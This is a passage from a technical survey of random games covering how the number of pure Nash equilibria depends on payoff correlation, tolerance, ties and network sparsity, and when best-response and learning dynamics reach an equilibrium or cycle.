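| λ = −1 (zero-sum) | 0.67 | 0.095 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| λ = 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 22 |
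| λ = 1 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Common interest | 1.3 | 93 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

At λ = 1, a hundred agents have a payoff correlation of only 0.029, yet the expected number of equilibria is about 70 billion. When there are many agents, this number grows by about 29% with each one added. The total number of profiles doubles with each agent, so only about one profile in 2 × 10¹⁹ is an equilibrium for a hundred agents. At λ = 0.1, the expected number of equilibria grows by about 3% per agent. This barely changes the expected number for ten agents but raises it considerably for a hundred, even though their payoff correlation is only 0.002.

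Counting pairs of agents also shows why group size matters. When ρ is very small, each pair multiplies the expected number of equilibria by about 1 + ρm², where m is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws and K is the number of actions per agent. This is because both agents' payoffs are typically about m above average at an equilibrium, and a positive correlation makes it more likely that both are high together. For two actions m² is 0.32, and for ten it is 2.4. A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand agents. A correlation of order 1/n² is therefore enough to change the expected number noticeably, and one of order 1/n makes it grow exponentially with n.

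Opposition works the same way in reverse. In a zero-sum game the payoffs at each profile add up to zero, so the agents can't all do unusually well together. Pradelski and Tarbush turn this into a bound. The best chance that everyone is content comes when all the agents get exactly the average payoff, zero, and at that payoff an agent beats each alternative with probability 1/2. The expected number of equilibria is then at most

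(K / 2ᴷ⁻¹)ⁿ.

This bound is (3/4)ⁿ for three actions and about (0.02)ⁿ for ten. For two actions it is 1, which doesn't establish whether the number of pure equilibria falls, but the exact calculation for normal payoffs shows that it does, by roughly a fifth with each added agent.

Neither theorem covers exact equilibria under mild opposition, where λ lies between −1 and 0, but the calculation above does for two actions and normal payoffs. At λ = −0.1, the expected number of pure equilibria eventually falls by about 3% with each added agent, so almost no very large game has one. For large n, even a small constant departure from independence (λ = 0) therefore leads to opposite results depending on its sign.

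The head start exists only because these models redraw every payoff when one agent switches. If a single switch barely changed the common term, each agent would gain much less by staying put.

### How the average determines the distribution

The expected number of equilibria is an average over games, so it can be high even when most games have none. An average of 22 could mean that most games have about 22 equilibria, or that one game in a million has 22 million and the rest have none. Pradelski and Tarbush rule out the second possibility for all their models with a single result, which they call their master theorem.

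The theorem starts by marking each profile as an equilibrium or not, and it requires three things of the marks. Every profile must have the same probability of a mark. Marks on profiles that differ in many agents' actions must be independent. And marks on nearby profiles must not cluster too strongly. The number of equilibria is the number of marks, and its average then settles the rest, subject to some conditions on how strong the local dependence is:

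- If the average tends to a constant c, the number tends to a Poisson distribution with mean c, and the probability of no equilibrium tends to e⁻ᶜ. Independent payoffs are the case c = 1.
- If the average grows without limit, the number is close to its average relative to its size, and its fluctuations approach a normal distribution. The probability of no equilibrium tends to 0.

The two cases are consistent, since a Poisson distribution with a large mean is approximately normal. If the expected number of equilibria tends to zero, as in zero-sum games with three or more actions, the probability of at least one equilibrium also tends to zero, because it can never exceed the expected number. Showing this requires no theorem about dependence.

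With a common term in the payoffs, only profiles that differ in one or two agents' actions depend on each other. Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on the private values there and at the profiles one switch away, and two profiles three switches apart have none of these in common. With a hundred agents and two actions each, 5,051 profiles lie within two switches of any given one, including itself. The variance of the number of equilibria is at most 5,051 times its average, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives

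P(no pure equilibrium) ≤ 5,051 / E.

With a hundred agents at λ = 1, E is about 70 billion, and fewer than one game in ten million lacks a pure equilibrium. For ten agents, the bound is 56/8.2, which is uninformative because it is larger than 1. The numerator grows only like n² while E grows exponentially, so the guarantee is weak for small groups and very strong for large ones. At λ = 0.1, the bound is still uninformative for a hundred agents, where E is 22.

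### Mixed equilibria multiply too

Berg and Weigt used methods from the physics of disordered materials to estimate the total number of equilibria, pure and mixed, in games between two agents with many actions. The total grows exponentially with the number of actions K, roughly as e^(SK). The rate S rises with the correlation between the agents' payoffs, from 0 in zero-sum games, which have a single equilibrium, to about 0.362 in common-interest games.

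Their calculation takes the logarithm of the average number of equilibria. A few games with exceptionally many equilibria can inflate that average, so the result is an upper bound on the typical number. Berg, in *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, averages the logarithm instead and gets almost the same rate, 0.358. Both results are physicists' calculations, not proofs, but Berg also listed every equilibrium in a hundred simulated games at each of several correlations, with 18 actions per agent. The number rose with the correlation as predicted, although games of that size still differed noticeably from the large-K formula. A proven upper bound for any two-agent game without numerical coincidences is about e^(0.955K) equilibria.

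Berg attributes the increase to the higher payoffs that agents get at equilibrium when their interests agree. At a mixed equilibrium, no action can earn an agent more than its equilibrium payoff, and more combinations of strategies meet this condition when that payoff is high.

When interests clash, pure equilibria become rare but mixed ones remain numerous. Berg finds that the total number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of actions for every correlation above −1, so a large two-agent game with ρ = −0.5 typically has a huge number of equilibria but no pure one. Even in a common-interest game with a hundred actions, the growth rate of 0.358 implies a total on the order of 10¹⁵, of which only about 50 are pure. *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* shows that large random two-agent games usually have a simple equilibrium in which each agent mixes only a few actions, and that a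 search can find one quickly.

Berg and Weigt point out that having many equilibria is a problem for a theory meant to predict behaviour, because the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the agents will play. The problem gets worse as the agents' interests align. Two agents with a hundred actions each have about fifty pure equilibria if they share the same interests, but may have none if their interests are opposed.

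## Near-optimal play, tied payoffs and sparse interaction

The counts so far are for games in which agents switch actions for any gain, however small, payoffs never tie, and every agent's action affects everyone else. Large groups have many more stable outcomes if agents overlook small gains or if payoffs often tie. They may have almost none if each agent affects only a few others.

### Ignoring small gains

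Suppose agents ignore any gain of ε or less. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that with independent payoffs and a bounded number of actions, the probability that a pure ε-equilibrium exists tends to 100% as the number of agents n grows, for any fixed ε above zero. When ε = 0, it tends to about 63%.

The tolerance raises each agent's chance of being content only slightly, but these chances multiply. Take payoffs that are uniform on an interval of length 1, so that ε is a fraction of the full payoff range. At a given profile, an agent is within ε of its best payoff with probability (1 + Kε − εᴷ)/K, compared with 1/K for an exact best response. Over n agents and Kⁿ profiles, the expected number of pure ε-equilibria is therefore

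(1 + Kε − εᴷ)ⁿ.

With two actions and ε = 0.01, games with a hundred agents have an average of 7.2 pure ε-equilibria. The number again follows a Poisson distribution very closely, so about 0.08% of these games have none, compared with 37% at ε = 0. With ten agents, the average rises only from 1 to 1.2. When ε is small, the average is about e^(nKε), so a tolerance starts to matter once it reaches roughly 1/(nK). For a thousand agents with ten actions each, this threshold is a ten-thousandth of the payoff range.

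These outcomes are stable only if the agents pass up small gains. Of the 7.2 outcomes in the example, only one on average is an exact equilibrium, and agents who always take their best action would move away from the others.

Pradelski and Tarbush point out that earlier theorems, including one by Azrieli and Shmaya (2013), guarantee a pure ε-equilibrium when no single agent can change another's payoff by much. Pradelski and Tarbush's random games almost never meet that condition, so neither set of results implies the other. A large population may therefore have nearly stable outcomes because each member has little influence on the others, a situation that these random games almost never include.

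### Tolerance against competition

Competition counteracts the effect of tolerance, but in Pradelski and Tarbush's model with a common-term weight λ, the probability of a pure ε-equilibrium still tends to 1 if λ stays above −2ε by a fixed margin. At λ = −0.1, for example, any tolerance ε above 0.05 is enough.

The factor of 2 comes from a worst case. Private values lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so their average is at most 1/2, and a negative common term lowers each agent's payoff by at most |λ|/2 at any profile. If one agent switches, the average at the new profile is almost certainly close to zero, and the loss disappears. An agent can therefore gain up to |λ|/2 from the change in the common term alone. A tolerance above |λ|/2 covers that gain, and the excess acts like a tolerance in a game with independent payoffs.

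This guarantee is conservative, because private values at an equilibrium rarely average 1/2. The best of K uniform draws exceeds the midpoint of the range by (K−1)/(2(K+1)) on average, which is 1/6 for two actions and 0.41 for ten. Under mild opposition, agents need a tolerance close to |λ| times this excess, which at λ = −0.1 is about 0.017 for two actions and 0.041 for ten.

For zero-sum games, where λ = −1, Pradelski and Tarbush also prove a result in the other direction. The probability of a pure ε-equilibrium tends to 0 as n grows if

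K(1/2 + ε)ᴷ⁻¹ < 1.

This theorem extends the zero-sum result of Scarsini and Rinott from exact equilibria to small positive tolerances. The proof follows the zero-sum bound in the previous section, except that an agent with the average payoff of zero comes within ε of each alternative with probability about 1/2 + ε instead of 1/2. With three actions and ε = 0.05, the left side is 3 × 0.55² = 0.91, which is below 1, so equilibria disappear. At ε = 0.1 it is 1.08, and the theorem no longer applies. With two actions, the theorem never applies, because the left side is exactly 1 at ε = 0 and larger for any positive ε.

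| Actions per agent (K) | The theorem rules out equilibria for ε below | Actual changeover, large n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | about 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.077 | about 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.169 | about 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.274 | about 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.455 | about 0.48 |

The last column comes from calculating how fast the expected number of ε-equilibria grows or shrinks with n. Below the changeover, the expected number shrinks exponentially, so almost no large game has an ε-equilibrium. Above the changeover, it grows exponentially, and the variance bound from the previous section then shows that almost every large game has one. As K increases, the changeover approaches 1/2, the value at which the −2ε condition guarantees existence, so the condition is tight for zero-sum games with many actions.

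A tolerance of 1/2 is half the distance between the worst and best possible payoffs, or 1.7 standard deviations, which is too large to count as near-optimal play. An agent with ten actions gains only 0.41 on average by switching from an action chosen at random to its best one, and at a random profile its action would be within the tolerance of its best one about 60% of the time. Slightly careless agents can therefore settle in a zero-sum game if they have two or three actions each, but with many actions they would have to be almost indifferent to their payoffs.

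### Payoffs on a coarse scale

Payoffs can also tie, for instance when they are marks out of ten. Suppose each payoff is an independent draw from L equally likely levels. An agent is now content if no alternative gives a strictly higher level. With two actions this happens with probability (1 + 1/L)/2, so the expected number of pure equilibria is

(1 + 1/L)ⁿ.

For a hundred agents, this is 1.01 with 10,000 levels, 2.7 with 100 levels and nearly 14,000 with 10 levels. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the transition occurs when L is of order n, for any bounded number of actions. If L grows faster than n, the number of pure equilibria tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1, as it does without ties. If L grows more slowly than n, the probability that a pure equilibrium exists tends to 1.

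Powers allowed ties in 1990 and still found the Poisson limit, whereas Amiet and colleagues found that the number of equilibria grows exponentially. The results differ because Powers used as many payoff levels as the game has action profiles, so ties became vanishingly rare as n grew, while Amiet and colleagues kept the probability of a tie between two payoffs fixed. If that probability is α′, a game with two actions per agent typically has about (1 + α′)ⁿ pure equilibria. *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) gives the example of a hundred players who each either win or lose at every profile, with equal probability. Here α′ is 1/2, and the game has about 1.5¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁷, pure equilibria.

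Ties and tolerance have nearly the same effect on the count. Pradelski and Tarbush show that L payoff levels correspond to a tolerance of about 1/(2L), or half a step on the scale. When L is close to n, this tolerance is of order 1/n, the size at which tolerance begins to matter when payoffs are continuous.

However, the equilibria that ties create are weak. Amiet and colleagues show that strict equilibria, in which every agent would be worse off switching actions, vanish in large games if the probability of a tie stays fixed. At a typical equilibrium of the win-or-lose game, about two thirds of the agents are indifferent between their two actions. These agents have no reason to switch, but the learning rules that Flokas and colleagues studied are not guaranteed to settle at such an equilibrium.

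### When agents affect only a few others

Daskalakis and colleagues studied graphical games in which each agent has two actions and its payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. At any profile, each agent is still best-responding with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 on every network. But the probability that at least one exists varies widely from network to network.

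The simplest sparse network consists of separate pairs. Each pair plays a random two-by-two game, which has no pure equilibrium with probability 1/8. The whole population has a pure equilibrium only if every pair does, so for a hundred agents the probability is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.13%. The average number of pure equilibria is still 1, because in the rare cases where every pair has one, the population has about 790 on average.

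Connected networks have the same weakness if every agent has few neighbours. Two neighbours may happen to play matching pennies against each other whatever everyone around them does, and then the whole game has no pure equilibrium. If each has at most d neighbours, the others around them have at most 2^(2d−2) combinations of actions, and the pair must play matching pennies in every one, which has probability at least

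(1/8)^(2^(2d−2)).

This is 1/4,096 for d = 2. It stays fixed as the network grows, while the number of pairs that share no member grows in proportion to n. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that the probability of a pure equilibrium is exponentially small in n on any network that has bounded degree (a fixed limit on each agent's number of neighbours) and a number of links that grows in proportion to n.

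The bound is weak at realistic sizes. For agents in a line, it is still 88% with a thousand agents, and for d = 3 it has no effect until there are about 10¹⁵ agents. The true probability falls much faster, because neighbouring agents can fail to settle in many less extreme ways. Working from one end of a line to the other gives the exact probability, which is 52% for ten agents and about 0.15% for a hundred. Each further agent reduces it by about 6%.

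Denser networks don't have this problem. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the number of equilibria again tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 if every small set of agents has somewhat more than log₂ n distinct neighbours per member, where n is the total number of agents. For a thousand agents, that means a little over ten neighbours each, without too much overlap. Suppose k agents change their actions at an equilibrium. More than k·log₂ n agents then face a new situation, and each is playing a best response with probability 1/2, so the new profile is also an equilibrium with probability below n⁻ᵏ. There are fewer than nᵏ ways to choose the k agents. With the extra margin that the theorem requires, equilibria therefore rarely come in clusters, and the average of 1 no longer comes from a few games with hundreds of equilibria.

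Pradelski and Tarbush extend this result to any bounded number of actions. They also show that a pure ε-equilibrium almost certainly exists on such networks when n is large, although their proof needs more neighbours as ε rises. With a thousand agents, uniform payoffs and ε = 0.1, the proof needs each agent to have about 13 neighbours.

Adding links can therefore first destroy equilibria and then restore them. Daskalakis and colleagues show this for networks whose links form at random. With no links, every agent picks its better action and an equilibrium always exists. Once the total number of links grows with n, there is almost always no equilibrium until the average number of neighbours approaches 0.5 ln n. Above 2 ln n, or about 14 neighbours for a thousand agents, the probability that an equilibrium exists rises to 63%. They did not settle what happens between those two values. With a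 thousand agents and two neighbours each on average, about 18 pairs are cut off from everyone else, and the chance that none of them plays matching pennies is about 10%.

Even with a small tolerance ε, a game on a sparse network may well have no pure equilibrium. With uniform payoffs, an isolated pair has no pure ε-equilibrium with probability (1−ε)⁸/8, which is 5.4% at ε = 0.1. At that tolerance, games made up of fifty separate pairs have about 36 million ε-equilibria on average, yet about 94% of them have none. Common interests can guarantee an equilibrium if they are strong enough to ensure that no part of the network lacks one. For instance, a pairwise game with reciprocity η = 1 has a potential on any network and so always has a pure equilibrium.

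In a large, sparse population, a few pairs without a stable outcome can also leave the whole game without an equilibrium. In the network of fifty separate pairs, about six pairs on average have no stable outcome and the other 44 do, but the game as a whole counts as having no equilibrium. The probability that an equilibrium exists is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are in conflict.

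## Whether agents who best-respond in turn reach an equilibrium

A game can have many pure equilibria that its agents never find. Two agents who best-respond in turn usually end in a cycle if they have many actions and independent payoffs. They usually reach an equilibrium if their payoffs agree often enough. With three or more agents, the order they move in also matters.

### A cycle and an equilibrium in one table

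In this game each agent has three actions. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 5, 1 | 2, 6 | 1, 3 |
| Row: 2 | 3, 5 | 6, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Row: 3 | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 5, 5 |

The only pure equilibrium is at the bottom right, where both agents get 5. If both start on action 1 and Column moves first, Column gains 5 by switching to action 2, and Row then gains 4 by doing the same. Column next gains 3 by returning to action 1, and Row gains 2 by doing the same, which puts them back where they began. Row averages 4 over each cycle and Column 3.5, so both would do better at the equilibrium. They never reach it because action 3 isn't the best reply to anything the other agent does in the cycle.

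If Row starts on action 1 and Column on action 3, the outcome depends on who moves first. Row would switch to action 3 and reach the equilibrium, while Column would switch to action 2 and enter the cycle. In general, the outcome depends on the starting action of the agent who moves second. Play reaches the equilibrium if that action is 3 and enters the cycle otherwise, so a random start ends in the cycle two times out of three.

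Pangallo and colleagues use this to measure how often play fails to settle. They divide the number of actions per agent that belong to cycles by that number plus the number of equilibria, which gives 2/(2+1) here. In larger games, some best replies belong to neither a cycle nor an equilibrium, but they can make more starting points lead to one or the other. The measure leaves them out because their effects average out over many games.

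### Two agents with independent payoffs

With independent payoffs and many actions, the agents almost always end in a cycle. To see why, suppose we draw each payoff only when an agent needs it to choose a move, which doesn't change the odds. When Column plays an action for the first time, Row compares K newly drawn payoffs, so its best reply is equally likely to be any of its K actions. If the reply is the action Row is already playing, neither agent gains by switching, and they are at an equilibrium. If it is an action Row played earlier and then left, Column will reply as it did before, and the agents are in a cycle. Otherwise Row's action is new, and the same reasoning applies to Column's reply.

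When each agent has K actions, the chance of reaching an equilibrium is about 1/K at every move, but the chance of closing a cycle keeps growing. After m moves each agent has played about m/2 different actions, so the next move closes a cycle with probability about m/(2K). Repeats come early for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. With 100 actions each, play has probably reached an equilibrium or begun to repeat within 17 moves, and with 1,000 actions within 53. An equilibrium is unlikely in so few moves because the chance of reaching one is only about 1/K per move.

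Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, give the exact probability of reaching a pure equilibrium:

(1/K) Σₜ Πᵢ (1 − ⌊i/2⌋/K), with t running from 1 to 2K and i from 1 to t,

where ⌊i/2⌋ is i/2 rounded down. For large K this is close to √(π/K).

| Independent payoffs, two agents | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
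|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game has a pure equilibrium | 0.875 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Best-response dynamics reaches one | 0.875 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.055 |

Knowing that an equilibrium exists therefore doesn't help much in predicting what two best-responding agents with many actions will do. Mimun and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching one still tends to 0 when the agents have different numbers of actions, as long as both numbers grow.

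### Two agents whose payoffs partly agree

But Mimun and colleagues prove that if Column's payoff copies Row's with any fixed probability p above 0, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium tends to 1 as K grows.

The proof also draws each payoff only when an agent needs it. Suppose Row moves to its best reply and the payoff at the new profile is shared. Row's payoff is the best of K draws, so Column's is too. Column compares it with K−1 payoffs not yet drawn. It beats all of them about half the time, in which case Column stays and the agents have reached an equilibrium. If Column moves, its new payoff is the best of about 2K draws. If that payoff is also shared, Row stays with probability about 2/3. After s shared profiles in a row, the chance that the next agent moves is about 1/(s+1).

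Each move lands on a shared profile with probability about p, so long runs of shared profiles are rare but eventually happen. The agents are unlikely to enter a cycle until they have made about √K moves. If K is large enough, they almost certainly meet a long enough run before they enter a cycle.

In a common-interest game, where every profile is shared (p = 1), agents who best-respond in turn reach an equilibrium very quickly. The probability that they have not reached one after t moves tends to 1/(t+1)! as K grows, and the average number of moves tends to e − 1, or about 1.7. For smaller p, the same derivation gives an average of 3.7 moves at p = 0.5 and about 20 at p = 0.1, provided K is very large.

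Whether the agents reach an equilibrium depends on K, the number of actions each has, and N, the number of equilibria. Each agent has K best replies, one to each action of the other, and N of these produce an equilibrium, so a move reaches an equilibrium with probability of about N/K. The agents can make roughly √K moves before they start to cycle, so they will probably reach an equilibrium if N is well above √K and probably fail if it is well below.

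With copied payoffs, N is about pK/2, so the change should come when p is near 1/√K. This is an estimate, not a theorem. The proof by Mimun and colleagues allows p to shrink as K grows, but only if it shrinks more slowly than any negative power of K. They leave open whether some rate of shrinking makes the probability converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The estimate also shows that the correlation ρ alone doesn't determine how often the agents reach an equilibrium. With a thousand actions and ρ = 0.1, copying produces 51 equilibria on average, and the agents should reach one about 87% of the time. Normally distributed payoffs with the same correlation produce only 2.6 equilibria on average, and the agents should reach one about 13% of the time. By Berg and Weigt's formula, the number of equilibria in the normal model outgrows √K only if ρ is above 1/3. When the correlation in that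 model is weak, the number of equilibria can therefore grow with K while the agents become less likely to find one.

### Cycles from agreement to opposition

In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) worked out how many cycles large two-agent games contain. With independent payoffs, the number of cycles in which each agent moves ℓ times tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ℓ. The probability that a large game contains at least one cycle with two moves per agent is therefore 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%. The probability is 28% for three moves per agent and about 10% for ten. The longest cycle has a length of order √K. The cycles and equilibria where play can end up number only about ½ ln K in total on average, or 3.5 for a thousand actions.

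Common-interest games have no best-response cycles. Karelas and colleagues find that when K is large, zero-sum games have about the same expected number of cycles of each length as games with independent payoffs. Opposed interests make play less stable mainly by removing equilibria.

Pangallo and colleagues report that only 2.7% of games with ten actions per agent have no cycle when ρ = −0.7. At ρ = 0 the share is about 39%. Best-response play must end in either a pure equilibrium or a cycle, so every game without a pure equilibrium has a cycle. Pure equilibria become scarce as ρ falls, which helps to explain the difference.

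Adding actions also makes cycles more common, even when payoffs are not opposed. With 30 actions and independent payoffs, Pangallo and colleagues calculate that 84% of games have at least one cycle, and 36% have cycles and no equilibrium. Their measure of the share taken up by cycles averages 0.70, which agrees with the exact formula for how often play fails to settle. In simulations with normal payoffs and correlations from −1 to 1, this share rose as ρ fell. Cycles came to dominate as K grew, unless ρ was large and positive, which fits the estimated threshold of 1/3.

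Symmetry between the agents also changes these numbers. In a symmetric game, each agent's payoff table is the mirror image of the other's, as with two copies of one program in identical positions. Karelas and colleagues report that large symmetric games have two pure equilibria on average instead of one, and the distribution they give implies that about 78% of these games have at least one. The number of cycles and equilibria together rises to about ¾ ln K. The agents' payoffs at the same profile are unrelated except where both choose the same action, so ρ is close to zero and can't be used to distinguish these games from asymmetric games with uncorrelated payoffs.

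### Whether cycles predict other kinds of learning

Few real agents respond only to the other side's last move. Pangallo and colleagues therefore tested whether best-response cycles also predict when more realistic learners fail to settle. They drew 1,000 two-agent games with 20 actions each and independent payoffs, and ran six learning rules on every game from 100 random starting points:

- Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely after it has paid better than the agent had come to expect.
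- Fictitious play best-responds to the opponent's whole record of past moves.
- Replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology, shifts probability towards actions that currently earn more than the agent's average.
- Experience-weighted attraction combines reinforcement learning with fictitious play.
- A noisy version of experience-weighted attraction learns from single moves, whereas the standard version uses the opponent's exact probabilities.
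- Level-k learning predicts the opponent's next strategy and responds to that.

They then grouped the games by their cycles and equilibria, and compared each group's predicted and observed failure rates. The weighted R², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect linear relation, was above 0.75 for all six rules. It was higher with five actions per agent, and lower with fifty, where it was still mostly above 0.6.

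These figures are averages over groups of games, so they overstate how well cycles predict what happens in any one game. To test that more directly, Pangallo and colleagues, in the same paper, replaced the payoff of each best reply with 1 and every other payoff with 0, which leaves the cycles unchanged. The correlation between a rule's failure rates on the original and simplified games ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, with an average of 0.51, so the sizes of the other payoffs also matter a good deal in a single game.

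One reason is that an agent often has other replies that are nearly as good as its best one. In an example from the paper, Column's best reply earns 16 and keeps the agents in a cycle, while another action earns 15 and leads out of it. A learner that remembers past rounds or chooses imprecisely may take the second action. When the researchers ran the learning rules on the stripped games, which have no near-best replies, the predictions became almost exact for every rule except fictitious play. Fictitious play often settles on mixed equilibria that best-response dynamics cannot reach.

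Learners who fail to settle usually behave chaotically rather than following the best-response cycle. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles indicate a more complicated payoff structure that makes learning hard in general. They excluded settings where learners forget so fast that they randomise whatever the payoffs are, so the results don't cover very forgetful agents.

### Why a smaller improvement can work better

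In better-response dynamics, an agent chooses at random among the actions that improve its payoff, instead of always taking the best one. According to Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza proved in 2021 that this process can reach an equilibrium where best-response dynamics fails to. In nearly every large two-agent game with independent payoffs that has a pure equilibrium, some sequence of better responses leads to one from every starting profile.

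The table at the start of this section shows how this can happen. When both agents play action 1, Column's best reply is action 2, which gives it 6 and keeps the cycle going. Action 3 gives Column only 3, but that is still better than its current 1. If Column switches to action 3, Row can improve from 1 to 5 by also switching to action 3, which brings both agents to the equilibrium.

In a two-agent game, once best-response play is under way, each profile can lead to only one next profile, so agents who return to an earlier profile must repeat the moves that followed it. Agents who accept any improvement often have dozens of options in a large game and may choose differently when they return to a profile. They also visit many profiles where neither agent is playing a best response, and some of these lie in the same row or column as an equilibrium.

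### Many agents and the order of moves

Two agents end up in the same place whether they move in random order or alternate. An agent that gets two turns in a row is already best-responding on the second, so it changes nothing, and the agents visit the same profiles as they would by alternating. With three or more agents, whether they ever reach an equilibrium can depend on the order of moves.

Heinrich and colleagues illustrate this with three agents who have two actions each. When the agents take turns in a fixed order, two of them cycle through four action profiles forever. The third would gain by switching actions at some point in the cycle, and its switch would open a path to the equilibrium, but its turn always comes when it can't gain by switching. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, the third eventually gets a turn when it would gain.

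In large games the difference is extreme. Let q = Kⁿ⁻¹ be the number of combinations of actions that the other agents can present to any one agent. For three or more agents with independent payoffs and a fixed rotation, Heinrich and colleagues prove that the probability P of reaching a pure equilibrium satisfies

1/(4√(nq)) ≤ P ≤ 6n√(ln q)/√q.

For a hundred agents with two actions each, the upper bound on the probability of reaching an equilibrium is below one in a hundred billion. Once an agent faces a combination of the others' actions that it faced on an earlier turn, it gives the same reply, the same agent moves next, and play repeats from there. The birthday problem applies here again, so the first repeat tends to come after roughly √q turns per agent, long before the agents are likely to reach an equilibrium.

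The bounds are too wide to be useful for small groups, but in simulations, agents in games with the same q reach an equilibrium at similar rates, regardless of how many agents and actions there are. Ten agents with two actions each have q = 512, so they should reach an equilibrium about as often as two agents with 512 actions each, who do so about 8% of the time.

Random order removes this obstacle, because a different agent may move when the same situation comes up again. Amiet and colleagues prove that if each agent has two actions and payoffs rarely tie, then among games that have a pure equilibrium, the probability that random-order play reaches one tends to 1 as n grows. With independent payoffs and no ties, about 63% of all games have a pure equilibrium, so random-order play succeeds in about that share. Heinrich and colleagues found the same in simulations with more than two actions,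 where the success rate was close to 63% even for small games with three or more agents.

Amiet and colleagues show that play in large games almost certainly reaches an equilibrium even with moderately frequent ties, as long as the probability of a tie between two payoffs is below 0.68. If that probability is below 1/2, the agents can reach every equilibrium from any given starting profile, but at 1/2 or above, some equilibria become unreachable.

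Heinrich and colleagues also simulated three agents taking turns in a fixed, repeating sequence that included some randomly chosen extra turns. With more extra turns in the sequence, the agents reached an equilibrium more often but took longer when they did. In potential games, where play always reaches an equilibrium, a fixed rotation is the fastest order on average.

### Connected games

Agents who best-respond in random order can reach an equilibrium only if some sequence of best responses leads to one. "Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics" (2023) calls a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead from every profile that isn't a pure equilibrium to every one that is. The paper shows that nearly all games with independent payoffs and a pure equilibrium are connected when the number of agents is large compared with the number of actions. At a typical profile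 many agents want to switch actions, so best responses can follow many routes, and few profiles are dead ends.

Their proof did not cover games with many actions, where in most profiles no agent is playing a best reply. Such games can easily arise, and Johnston and colleagues mention debates between AI models, in which a move is a piece of text. In June 2026 they extended the result to these games and found that with a fixed number of agents, a small share of games stays unconnected however many actions there are. Among games with a pure equilibrium, this share approaches 1.3% for three agents and 0.002% for four as the number of actions grows.

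The 1.3% comes from equilibria that very few other profiles lead to. We can trace best responses backwards from an equilibrium. Any of the n agents can make the last move into it, which gives n groups of K−1 neighbouring profiles. We can go back another step from a neighbour if one of the other n−1 agents is playing its best reply there. Each of these agents does so with probability 1/K at each neighbour, so when K is large, each group leads back to about n−1 further groups on average.

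With three agents, each group leads to two more on average, and the region that can reach the equilibrium usually keeps growing. Occasionally it dies out early, just as a family name can die out even in a growing population. The probability x that the branch starting from one group dies out is the smallest solution of

x = e^((n−1)(x−1)),

and the equilibrium is cut off if all n branches die out, which has probability xⁿ. For three agents x is about 0.2, so xⁿ is 0.8%. A game can have several equilibria, and one that is cut off is enough to make it unconnected, which is why the share of unconnected games is somewhat higher.

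With two agents, each group leads back to only one other group on average, and a process with that average is certain to die out. In a large two-agent game, best responses therefore lead to a typical equilibrium from only a tiny part of the payoff table. This also explains why two agents with independent payoffs so rarely reach an equilibrium.

Johnston and colleagues show that the connected share tends to 1 as the number of agents grows, however many actions each agent has. A simple rule therefore leads agents to a pure equilibrium in nearly all large games that have one. At each step, every agent updates with some fixed probability, independently of the others, and those that update best-respond to the previous profile. Nobody has to organise the turns, and the agents don't need to know one another's payoffs.

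### How long the search takes

These theorems guarantee that play eventually reaches an equilibrium, but getting there can take very many moves. When the agents reach a profile for the first time, the agent that just moved is already best-responding. The profile is an equilibrium only if the other n−1 agents are too, which has probability at most 1/Kⁿ⁻¹ with independent payoffs. The chance of reaching an equilibrium within t moves is therefore at most about t/Kⁿ⁻¹, whatever the order of moves. Heinrich and colleagues prove this bound for agents that move in a fixed rotation.

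With two actions each, ten agents need at least 256 moves for an even chance of reaching an equilibrium, thirty agents need about 270 million, and a hundred need about 3 × 10²⁹. In large groups with independent payoffs, agents who best-respond in random order are in effect searching blindly through a vast number of profiles. To an observer, they would seem never to settle, even in a connected game with a pure equilibrium.

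### Many agents with correlated payoffs

All the many-agent theorems in this section assume that different agents' payoffs are independent. The results for correlated payoffs cover only two agents. Karelas and colleagues treat the extremes of common-interest and zero-sum games, while Mimun and colleagues treat partial agreement and list games with more than two agents as future work. The studies of best-response dynamics with correlated payoffs that Johnston and colleagues cite also cover two agents. None of these theorems establishes whether best-responding in turn leads to an equilibrium when a large population has a weak common interest, although pure equilibria almost certainly exist in that case.

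A rough estimate suggests that the agents would still take far too long to find an equilibrium. For a hundred agents with two actions each and a common-term weight λ of 1, the expected number of pure equilibria is about 70 billion. The chance that a newly visited profile is an equilibrium rises by the same factor, but only to about 10⁻¹⁹, so the agents would need roughly 10¹⁹ moves. They make no steady progress towards an equilibrium because each move redraws every payoff, and with a payoff correlation of only 0.029, the mover's gain barely predicts whether the others are better off.

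In a common-interest game, every time an agent switches to a better action, everyone's payoff rises. When many agents take turns in random order, each switch roughly halves, on average, the share of action profiles with a higher payoff. The agents reach an equilibrium after roughly ln n switches, where n is the number of agents, or about five switches for a hundred agents.

Agents who best-respond in turn can reach an equilibrium without a high payoff correlation ρ. Perfectly reciprocal pairwise games (η = 1) have a potential, so a hundred agents reach one even when they move in a fixed rotation, although ρ is only 0.01.

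## Learning from past payoffs when each agent has many actions

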